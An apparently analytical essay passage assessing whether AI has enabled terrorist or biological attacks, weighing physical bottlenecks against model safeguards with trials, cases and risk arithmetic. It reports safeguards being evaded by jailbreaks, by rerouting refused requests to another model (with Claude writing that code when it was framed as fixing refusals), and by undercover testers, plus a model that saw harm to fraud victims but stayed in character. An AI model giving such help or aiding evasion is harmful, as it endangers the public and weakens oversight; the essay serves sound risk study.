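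Attackers may still have a lot of work to do after AI advises them. ISWAP, for example, used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross the trenches around fortified bases. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The group later used the technique in a successful attack. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, remarks that a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped just as much. Either way, the fighters had to learn by practising, and an insurgency, unlike a lone attacker, can lose 18 people in training and carry on.

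Attack statistics don't show how much AI helped. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* cites the Global Terrorism Index, which recorded 20 ISWAP attacks in 2024 and 92 in 2025. The 2025 attacks killed 384 people, or about four per attack. The rise in attacks came after AI training began, but the figures don't link the two, and insurgents gain and lose ground for many reasons, such as where the army is deployed.

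Boko Haram matters for premise 3 because, unlike the lone attackers, it regularly kills on a large scale. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, according to ASIS International. Some died in battles, which the definition of a mass-casualty attack excludes, but many died in raids on civilians. In September 2024, gunmen believed to belong to Boko Haram killed around 100 villagers, possibly more, at Mafa in Yobe state. Nobody has publicly linked AI to that raid, but Juelich's interviewees describe routine AI use, most of it in 2024, so it would not be surprising if someone had consulted a chatbot before a massacre of this size.

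Juelich describes the group's use of AI as having remained conventional. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, but they did not describe using AI to pursue chemical or biological weapons.

### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that, beginning in the summer of 2025, hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that some had received detailed instructions. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that biology and terrorism specialists reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, employees said that high school biology students could have followed some of the guides. OpenAI had classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer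 of 2025 because it might help people with limited education create biological hazards. It reportedly lowered the rating that autumn even though staff kept finding problematic answers.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not alert the authorities. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) explains that American law did not require it to. The company replied that most of the queries concerned poisons, that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them before release, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers queries to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger. The lack of referrals suggests that OpenAI did not consider any of these users a credible danger. It may have been right, but outsiders can't check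 because the conversations aren't public.

The report shows that a safeguard failed and a harmful answer reached people who should not have had it, but not that hundreds of people tried to make a weapon. An attempt requires someone to want to hurt people, decide to act, obtain materials and start work, and asking a question doesn't show that someone has done any of these things. People ask about poisons because they are writing a novel, studying for an exam, worried about something in the garden, curious about whether the chatbot will answer, or testing it. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes a New York Times report for which biosecurity experts questioned chatbots about acquiring and spreading pathogens and received strikingly detailed suggestions. In a company's logs, these experts would look much like attackers.

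As a rough calculation, if 500 people asked and one in 100 was serious, there were five potential attackers, each of whom still had to carry out every later step of an attack. If one in 10,000 was serious, there was probably none. We can't determine from the newspaper's findings which rate is closer. The number who asked could also be higher than 500, because "hundreds" can only include the users OpenAI noticed, and a careful attacker would try to avoid notice.

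Even an explicit threat can be hard to interpret. In October 2026 police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man after Interpol flagged his conversations with Claude, in which he allegedly said he would shoot children at a childcare centre near his home. Prosecutors warned of a "catastrophic" outcome if he were released (Singh 2026, *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*). His lawyer described the messages as a stress-induced outburst after the man had tried to use the chatbot to treat an ear infection. He was charged with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend, which does not require the police to show that he had prepared an attack. In British Columbia, by contrast, no one reported the attacker's conversations to the police before the attack.

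At least one CBRN case went beyond questions. In 2025 Indian authorities arrested a doctor who was allegedly plotting to attack crowded areas of major cities with a plant toxin, and Inc. cites an Indian Express report that officials had recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. A doctor would already have some relevant training, and the history does not show that ChatGPT brought him any closer to a usable weapon. Scientists linked to states have also asked AI for help with biology, but nobody has tied their requests to an attack.

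### What has not happened

Several different claims could pass for premise 3, and the record supports them to different degrees.

| Claim | State of the public record, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody has used AI to prepare a fatal attack | False |
| AI has never made an attack deadlier | Doubtful: former Boko Haram members describe stronger bombs, but nobody has measured the effect |
| No group that uses AI has carried out a mass-casualty attack | Almost certainly false, because of Boko Haram |
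| AI has not mattered to the outcome of any mass-casualty attack | No known counterexample, but hard to rule out for insurgencies |
| No mass-casualty attack would have been impossible without AI | No known counterexample |
| Nobody has carried out a CBRN attack with help from AI | No known counterexample; at least one alleged plot |

The defensible version of premise 3 is therefore that there is no public evidence that AI mattered to the outcome of a mass-casualty attack, which is weaker than saying that no such attack has happened. It is also a claim about single attacks, so it could hold even if AI contributed to many deaths across many attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to affect terrorism gradually, by lowering the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning. If AI made each of 100 attacks slightly deadlier, the extra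 deaths could equal the toll of a mass-casualty attack even though none of the 100 depended on AI.

In some places, we can also learn very little from the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks. Cook reports that the 45 attacks in the EU in 2025 killed six people in total and that none was a major mass-casualty incident, so there could not have been an AI-enabled one. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analyses 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries, most of them published in 2025, and finds that the services regard the terrorist threat as persistent but not fundamentally transformed. These services see intelligence that the public does not, so their assessment is some evidence against a large hidden effect of AI in Europe. It is weaker evidence about newer models, which the services had not yet had time to assess.

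### What could hide a case

DW notes that security agencies often withhold how an attacker used AI. They may want to protect a trial or avoid publicizing a method. Some details emerge later in court filings. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that these filings increasingly document chat logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or for approval of their plans. But trials can take years, and there is no trial if the attacker dies.

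Foiled plots don't count as mass-casualty attacks because nobody was hurt, but one might have become an AI-enabled attack if the police had arrived a month later. A record of completed attacks will therefore understate what AI could have done, especially where policing is effective. Early arrests also leave less evidence to examine. If a suspect asked a chatbot for help but built nothing, nobody can test whether the help was any good.

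Investigators may also never find the chats. Attackers can delete them, destroy their phones or run an open-weight model on their own computer, which leaves no record with any company. In Boko Haram, ordinary fighters generally could not use the AI tools, so they passed questions up to commanders or the AI team, who passed the answers back down. A search of an ordinary fighter's phone would therefore find no trace of AI, even if a chatbot had shaped the whole raid.

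AI is unlikely to have played a decisive but unnoticed part in a mass-casualty attack in a rich country, because such attacks lead to large investigations, and police, journalists and victims' lawyers now look for chatbot use. Its role would be much easier to miss in a war zone. Islamic State's trainers began teaching ISWAP to use AI in 2023, but the details became public only in July 2026, after a researcher interviewed former members in person.

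## The case that physical work is the limit

People who think physical work limits catastrophic misuse accept that AI gives useful advice, but argue that advice is only one of the things an attacker needs. Someone also has to obtain materials, make the weapon, test it and deliver it, which takes equipment and practical skill. ISWAP used AI to work out how to jump a trench on a motorcycle, but 18 of its fighters died practising the jump.

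*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides an attacker's capacity into six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A chatbot can supply much of the knowledge and save some time. It helps much less with the other four, since even a perfect protocol does not give an attacker a laboratory.

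### Skill that instructions leave out

The best-developed version of the argument is *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. It draws partly on extensive interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The evidence suggests that, however much a programme spends, biological weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely work as well as their makers hoped, mainly because the necessary tacit knowledge is hard to acquire.

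Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* illustrates the idea with the most basic thing biologists do, moving liquid from one container to another. A written protocol gives the volume but not the feel for whether the pipette has drawn up the right amount, which people usually acquire by watching someone else and then practising.

The same problem arises at factory scale. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how the Soviet Union designed an anthrax weapon at a Russian institute and sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to be produced. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment and conditions took another three years, and the result still differed from the original.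 The whole effort took five years, although the staff were professionals backed by a superpower. This shows that detailed instructions can be of little use on their own. The delay is not a good guide to how long a small group would need, because a terrorist might settle for something much cruder than a Soviet military weapon.

Some tacit knowledge consists of tips that experts haven't written down, which a model could collect and pass on. Some analysts treat all of it this way, but Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people also do things that matter to an experiment without noticing. Others pick up these habits only by working alongside them for a long time. A team can also know more than any of its members, and lose that knowledge when it breaks up.

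The tacit knowledge barrier can still shrink. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued that information technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but that analysts who ignored what remained would misjudge the threat.

Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to judging a technology by its effect on the first stage of a weapons programme. Once a programme has a dangerous microbe, it still has to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to spread it. Each stage needs different skills and can ruin the work of the one before. Both the American and the Soviet programmes at times had contamination problems they could not solve.

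### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. The cult is the usual test case for this argument because it had much of what a lone attacker lacks. A team led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig interviewed and corresponded with former cult leaders for the report *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that work to explain why the cult's biological weapons programme failed.

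By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and it bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

Between 1990 and 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a bacterial toxin and then anthrax. Its attempts at the toxin yielded an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid, and it sprayed large volumes near targets including the Japanese parliament and an airport. The attacks apparently hurt no one. Cult members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill either, and the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, William Rosenau (2001) took the failure as a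 sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people had alleged. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like Aum waste their time.

Aum pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones and ended up relying on them. It built production facilities and made enough sarin to kill people on several occasions. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the report's launch, Danzig explains the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The head of the biological programme was trained to work with viruses and lacked that feel for bacteria. If Danzig is right, tacit knowledge is a much stronger barrier to biological weapons than to chemical ones, and the case for a physical bottleneck in chemical weapons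 must rest more on materials, equipment and staff.

Bleek thinks bungling contributed about as much to the failure as physical difficulty did. For example, the cult began mass-producing its anthrax without any evidence that the strain could make people ill. A competent adviser would have objected, and a chatbot can fill that role. AI might therefore have corrected some of Aum's mistakes, even though it could not have done the laboratory work.

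Fear of the police also hindered Aum. It decided not to buy bacteria from legitimate collections because investigators might trace the purchase. In 1990, after police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. The police were less of a threat than Aum feared. They took samples in 1993 when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, but did not test them until after the subway attack.

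Bleek nevertheless thinks the failure had several causes, any one of which would have been enough. If Aum had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had grown the strain, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and their crude methods would still have sickened few other people.

### A chain of six steps

Suppose an attack takes two planning steps and four physical steps, and a novice has a 0.2 chance of completing each. The chance of completing all six is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. If AI raises the chance at each planning step to 0.8 but doesn't help with the physical steps, the chance of completing all six becomes 0.8² × 0.2⁴, or 0.001024. The novice is then 16 times as likely to succeed, but the chance of success is still only about one in a thousand.

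| Help from AI | Chance at each planning step | Chance at each physical step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 in 15,625 |
| Good help with planning | 0.8 | 0.2 | About 1 in 980 |
| Perfect help with planning | 1 | 0.2 | 1 in 625 |
| Good help with planning, some with physical work | 0.8 | 0.4 | About 1 in 60 |

A fraudster who sends 100,000 messages with a 0.1% success rate gets 100 victims. If AI made each message 16 times as effective, there would be 1,600 victims, and the police would soon notice. But with ten novice attackers a year, the same improvement would raise the rate from one successful attack in about 1,560 years to one in about 98, and no one could detect that change from a few years of records.

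The lack of attacks therefore doesn't show that AI's help is worthless, because a physical bottleneck could make almost every attempt fail even if AI gave a large uplift. Evidence of a large uplift also doesn't show that the bottleneck has gone. "AI makes novices 16 times as dangerous" and "AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to a novice's chances" describe the same result, so people who quote different figures can seem to disagree when they don't.

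The table also shows that perfecting planning help that is already good adds little to the overall chance of success, while doubling the chance at each of the four physical steps multiplies it by another 16. An AI system that made people moderately better at laboratory work would therefore increase the danger far more than one that gave perfect planning help.

The calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step and that the steps are independent, and neither is true of real projects. If the attacker could try each physical step five times, with a fresh 0.2 chance of success each time, they would get through a step about 67% of the time. With good planning help, they would complete the whole attack about 13% of the time, which would make the bottleneck look rather weak. But retries use up materials, give the police more time, and help only an attacker who notices that a step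 has failed. Aum persisted for years, apparently without establishing whether its bacteria were dangerous.

Skill also carries over from one step to the next. Suppose ten out of 1,000 would-be attackers are trained and have a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each step, with or without AI. Between two and three of them would succeed overall. The other 990, who are novices, would add 0.06 successes without AI and about one with it. This 16-fold improvement for novices would raise the total number of successes by only about a third, because trained people already accounted for most of them.

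Forecasters may have reasoned similarly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they considered a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. Those figures are consistent if novices initially account for about a quarter of the risk and the rest stays the same.

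### What happened when novices tried

The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had a stocked laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves techniques that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe materials instead of a dangerous virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

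So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. Active Site concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect, which seems right for those models and users.

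The trial's details support the physical explanation less strongly than its headline result does. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and uncontaminated, to be hard for people without a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the group with AI managed it. Participants struggled much more with assembling pieces of DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Those are information problems, which a better model could fix. But the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attacker would have more physical work than the participants did.

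The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, gives conflicting evidence. It says that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and does not say how novices without AI did. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the one task where they checked, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile until the institute publishes its figures.

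AI has a clearer effect on work done at a computer. The institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices who worked with AI on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours could match or exceed experts. People who believe physical work is the bottleneck would predict this large benefit on written and computer-based tasks and a small one in the laboratory.

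### Is hands-on skill overrated?

In the June 2025 version of their paper for the American research institute RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that building a biological weapon takes skills nobody can put into words. They list the "elements of success", from acquiring materials to carrying out procedures, and maintain that a model can describe them all. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA that anyone could buy. The guidance was accurate, and Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

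People can receive accurate guidance and still fail to follow it successfully. The participants in the Active Site trial had newer models, but very few of them finished. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that novices, unlike the experts who test models, cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. But the cell culture result favours Brent and McKelvey, because more than half of the internet-only group learned a supposedly tacit skill without a teacher or AI.

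Their Norwegian example doesn't show that biological weapons are easy to make. The man made an explosive, and chemistry is where Danzig thinks a trained person can follow a recipe. According to Bleek, his manifesto also advocated biological weapons, particularly anthrax, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium. This is only weak support for the view that biology is harder, because he may never have tried to get it.

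Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tried to show that the materials are also within reach. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that in 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. The chatbot gave accurate instructions and explained which materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. Esvelt has continued to test chatbots and has shared conversations with them about how to spread biological agents and which ones would do the most damage to farming.

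The Active Site trial supplied the materials, so it did not test whether people could obtain them. Esvelt's demonstration helps fill that gap. If a determined person can buy the pieces, supply is a weaker barrier than those who see physical work as the limit usually assume. But Esvelt left the pieces unassembled, and he is an expert who knew what to ask and could recognise a correct answer. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, and doubted that an amateur could do it. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford told the newspaper that there is an enormous difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2025 laboratory evidence on novices broadly supports the claim.

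That evidence may be out of date if AI can now teach hands-on work. The *International AI Safety Report* describes models that give tailored advice in real time over video and audio. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on photographs of problems novices run into, such as contamination or nonsensical instrument readings. Until shortly before the institute's report, the models' advice was far worse than that of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory, but in mid-2025 models outperformed experts for the first time. An assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center says that models can help substitute for tacit knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

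Participants in the Active Site trial could use this kind of help, and 60% of those with AI uploaded images. The number of images they uploaded did not predict whether they succeeded at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn techniques like these better from a demonstration than from text. Sending a photograph is also a poor substitute for working beside an expert, because a novice has to realise that something is wrong before photographing it. A system that watched through a camera all day and interrupted at the right moment could remove that difficulty. It might also notice important habits that an expert would never think to mention. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a system on work like this, and the models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, so the results offer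 little reassurance about what a novice could do with a current model and a good camera.

### Hiring a laboratory, or already having one

Attackers could also try paying someone else to do the laboratory work. The New York Times notes that scientists can split a sensitive project into tasks for private laboratories and have a chatbot manage the logistics. A contractor who saw only one innocent-looking part would have no reason to go to the police, unlike an accomplice who understood the purpose. Aum had a version of this arrangement. Bleek thinks many of the ordinary members who staffed its weapons facilities probably did not know what they were helping to make.

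The physical work would still have to happen, and a paying customer leaves records, so much would depend on how carefully laboratories check their clients and orders. Splitting up a project also means that each part has to fit the next, and Ouagrham-Gormley identifies this integration as one of the main places where weapons programmes fail. An attacker who had never done the work would struggle to tell which contractor's part was at fault. A capable AI system might be quite good at that, however, since it mostly involves reading results and reasoning about them. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI agents can also operate some laboratory equipment. If automated laboratories become cheap and easy to hire, the bottleneck would depend less on anyone's skill and more on who is allowed to place an order.

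Other people already have the training and the laboratory, so they need neither a coach nor a contractor. Palacios told The New York Times that AI in the hands of experienced actors worried him. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that such people's main difficulty is often turning a virus into a weapon, rather than making one. He also said that some of the conversations Esvelt shared could help skilled biologists refine their plans. The *International AI Safety Report* treats it as an open question whether AI mainly helps novices or people with expertise. The Active Site trial can't settle that question because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

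The anthrax letters of 2001 show what one such person may be able to do. They killed five Americans, whereas Aum's biological programme, which had far more people and money, is thought to have killed no one. The FBI concluded that the sender was an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. If that is right, he had already overcome most of the barriers that stopped Aum, without AI.

People who believe in the physical bottleneck can accept all of this, because their claim is mainly about those who lack skills and equipment. But many thousands of people around the world already know how to handle dangerous microbes and have somewhere to do it, and the difficulty of laboratory work can't explain why almost none of them has ever used that ability to attack anyone.

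## The case that safeguards are the limit

AI developers restrict help with weapons more tightly than help with persuasion. If chatbots write charming messages for anyone but refuse to help grow a pathogen, we should expect plenty of AI-enabled fraud and no AI-enabled biological attacks, even if the laboratory work is easy. In the formula N × h × w, this explanation depends on h being low, where h is the share of would-be attackers who get help that matters despite the safeguards.

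If safeguards are the limit, the first AI-enabled mass-casualty attack will probably happen after they fail. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

Safeguards don't have to catch every harmful request to stop an attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assumes that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, whereas a fraudster may need only one good message. Suppose every harmful request carries a one in ten risk of losing the account. A fraudster who makes one request has a 90% chance of keeping the account, but someone who makes 50 has about a 0.5% chance (0.9 to the power of 50). However, an attacker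 can open new accounts, and the risks are not independent, because one jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) might work on all 50. For this reason Anthropic worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject without making the answers worse.

The evidence so far suggests that safeguards can withstand attempts at universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, nine months after it upgraded its classifiers, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for them. It was paying outside testers up to $45,000 for a new one, and more than 100 testers were active in a typical month. They and other testers found some jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix them. Most of these jailbreaks, however, seemed to make the model's answers worse. This evidence comes from Anthropic's account of its own product, and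 the company concedes that its searches of private forums may have missed some jailbreaks.

### Why fraud is hard to block

Most of what a fraudster asks for is harmless in itself. The studio that ran thousands of AI personas on its dating apps gave Claude instructions that read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic found that no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged. In a few sampled conversations, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A safeguard would have had to examine the whole business to recognise the fraud reliably.

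Some weapons-related work is just as hard to recognise. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find goods with military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic notes that each request, whether for a price enquiry, a tender document or a supplier search, looked mundane.

Developers have safeguards against fraud, even though it is hard to recognise. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for the UK AI Security Institute on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Police and policy experts helped check the scenarios. Each test was a conversation of 12 fixed questions that followed a crime through six stages, from planning and researching the target to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. One version stated the criminal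 purpose openly, and another asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security.

Across 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of the models' responses were refusals or too generic to use, and only 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately. Safeguards made a clear difference, as the ready-to-use share was 22.5% on two models that other people had modified to remove them. Both modified models were small, so limited ability may explain why that share wasn't higher. Innocent pretexts also drew more useful responses, raising the average score by 0.86 points on a six-point scale.

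These results seem to conflict with the many documented cases of AI-enabled fraud, partly because Mai and colleagues tested only text, while many of the best-known frauds used faked faces and voices. They also did not try sophisticated jailbreaks, and most of their questions were about how to commit a fraud, which an experienced gang already knows. The dating-app studio, for example, had the skills to deceive people but used Claude to write more than two million friendly messages, and Claude had no information about what they were for.

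Refusals are much better at withholding know-how than at withholding labour. A fraudster mainly wants labour, so refusals are a minor inconvenience, but a novice who wants to make a weapon needs the know-how. The same kind of safeguard could therefore fail to stop fraud and still prevent mass-casualty attacks, even if developers put equal effort into both.

### When the protection arrived

Developers did not put equal effort into safeguards against fraud and against mass-casualty attacks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that every safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk by July 2025. Its reasons for concentrating on biology are that an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper DNA and standard laboratory kits were already making the materials easier to get.

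Anthropic introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can operate a computer for its user. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reports that the agent was the first product OpenAI classed as having "high" capability for biological risk. OpenAI trained it to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, sent suspicious requests to experts for review and monitored use more closely. Both companies called these measures precautionary.

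By then, chatbots had been in wide public use for about two and a half years, with no known biological attack carried out with their help. The upgraded safeguards can't explain the absence of attacks in that period. People who credit safeguards can reply that earlier models weren't capable enough to need them, and Anthropic's tests partly support this. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with AI used versions without safeguards. Anthropic reported that people with only the internet scored 25%. People with Claude Sonnet 4, which the company released without the upgraded safeguards, scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4, which it put behind the new classifiers, scored 63%. Even the plans written with Opus 4 all contained critical failures.

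That policy is sensible, but it makes the effect of safeguards very hard to measure. The leading closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, get safeguards at the same time as the capabilities those safeguards cover. Doctors face the same problem when they give a drug only to the sickest patients, because comparing those who took it with those who didn't won't show whether it works.

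| | Basic safeguards | Upgraded biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable closed models | Common, especially before May 2025. No known biological attack, but the models had less help to give | Rare, because developers see little need |
| More capable closed models | Rare, because developers try to prevent it | Common since mid-2025. No known biological attack, but safeguards and physical work would both explain that |

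The most informative evidence would come from capable models with only basic safeguards, which developers try not to release. They have not always succeeded, as ChatGPT's reported answers about poisons show, but the intentions of the people who asked are unknown.

Specialised biological models partly avoid this problem. They process gene and protein sequences instead of conversation, so they cannot detect a user's intentions and refuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a detailed assessment of 57 leading tools, which found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Capable tools have therefore been available with little protection, and no known attack has used one. However, these tools are mainly useful to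 people with training, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence about the novices whom chatbot safeguards are meant to stop.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse gives the most detailed public account of biological safeguards in operation. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. All the scientists got around the company's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim they intended harm.

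One case is good evidence that safeguards can reduce the quality of the help AI gives, even when they don't stop the research. A researcher used Anthropic's models over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only its weakest class of models. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given.

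In another case, the work moved to a different model. A platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Claude's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. But the platform's developer had built a system that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for an improved version of the rerouting system, because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. If users can switch models this easily, protection depends on the safeguards of the least protected model that can do the job.

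In the other three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, so the classifiers did not block the work. Two other researchers, both on state-supported programmes, used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins. They presented the work as largely therapeutic, with goals such as new painkillers, although one told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identity of a toxin and some viral proteins.

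Anthropic says its classifiers allowed the venom and toxin work by design. They are meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and the same research on a new compound can lead to a medicine or a poison. Since classifiers can't be relied on to determine which a skilled user wants, Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. It has also restricted biological research more broadly in its newer models, most notably Claude Fable 5.

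Anthropic calls these cases evidence of research with possible military uses by state-linked scientists who routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases also don't include the person the safeguards explanation is mostly about, a novice who wanted to kill many people and gave up because a chatbot refused. Such people may be too rare to appear, or they may leave after one refusal without doing anything that looks worth investigating. The cases do show that patient, skilled users can get a lot of help. If a scientist with that patience and skill wanted to carry out an attack, chatbot safeguards would probably be a small obstacle.

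### Tests of how easily safeguards fail

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested the leading chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok undercover in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced feasible plans for attacks, each in less than 12 hours. Two gave information for building and setting off a bomb designed to cause mass casualties, and the other two planned attacks on the electrical grid.

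Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the testers got past these safeguards with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance of the proposed targets and interviews with experts. It acknowledges that the information was not new, but sees the danger in chatbots assembling in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

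The test is strong evidence that safeguards against conventional attacks were weak in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about biological weapons, which it does not appear to have covered. In September 2026, Anthropic described its classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development as recently launched, so they were probably not in place when GAO ran its test. GAO also built nothing, so calling the plans feasible means only that experts thought they could work.

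Tech Against Terrorism has tested far more models, with simpler questions. In a July 2026 pilot, it put almost 2,500 single questions to 27 leading models, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). It found that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help, even though the testers didn't follow up refusals or try to wear the models down. In October it published results for more than 130 models. Some of the prompts began, "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm."

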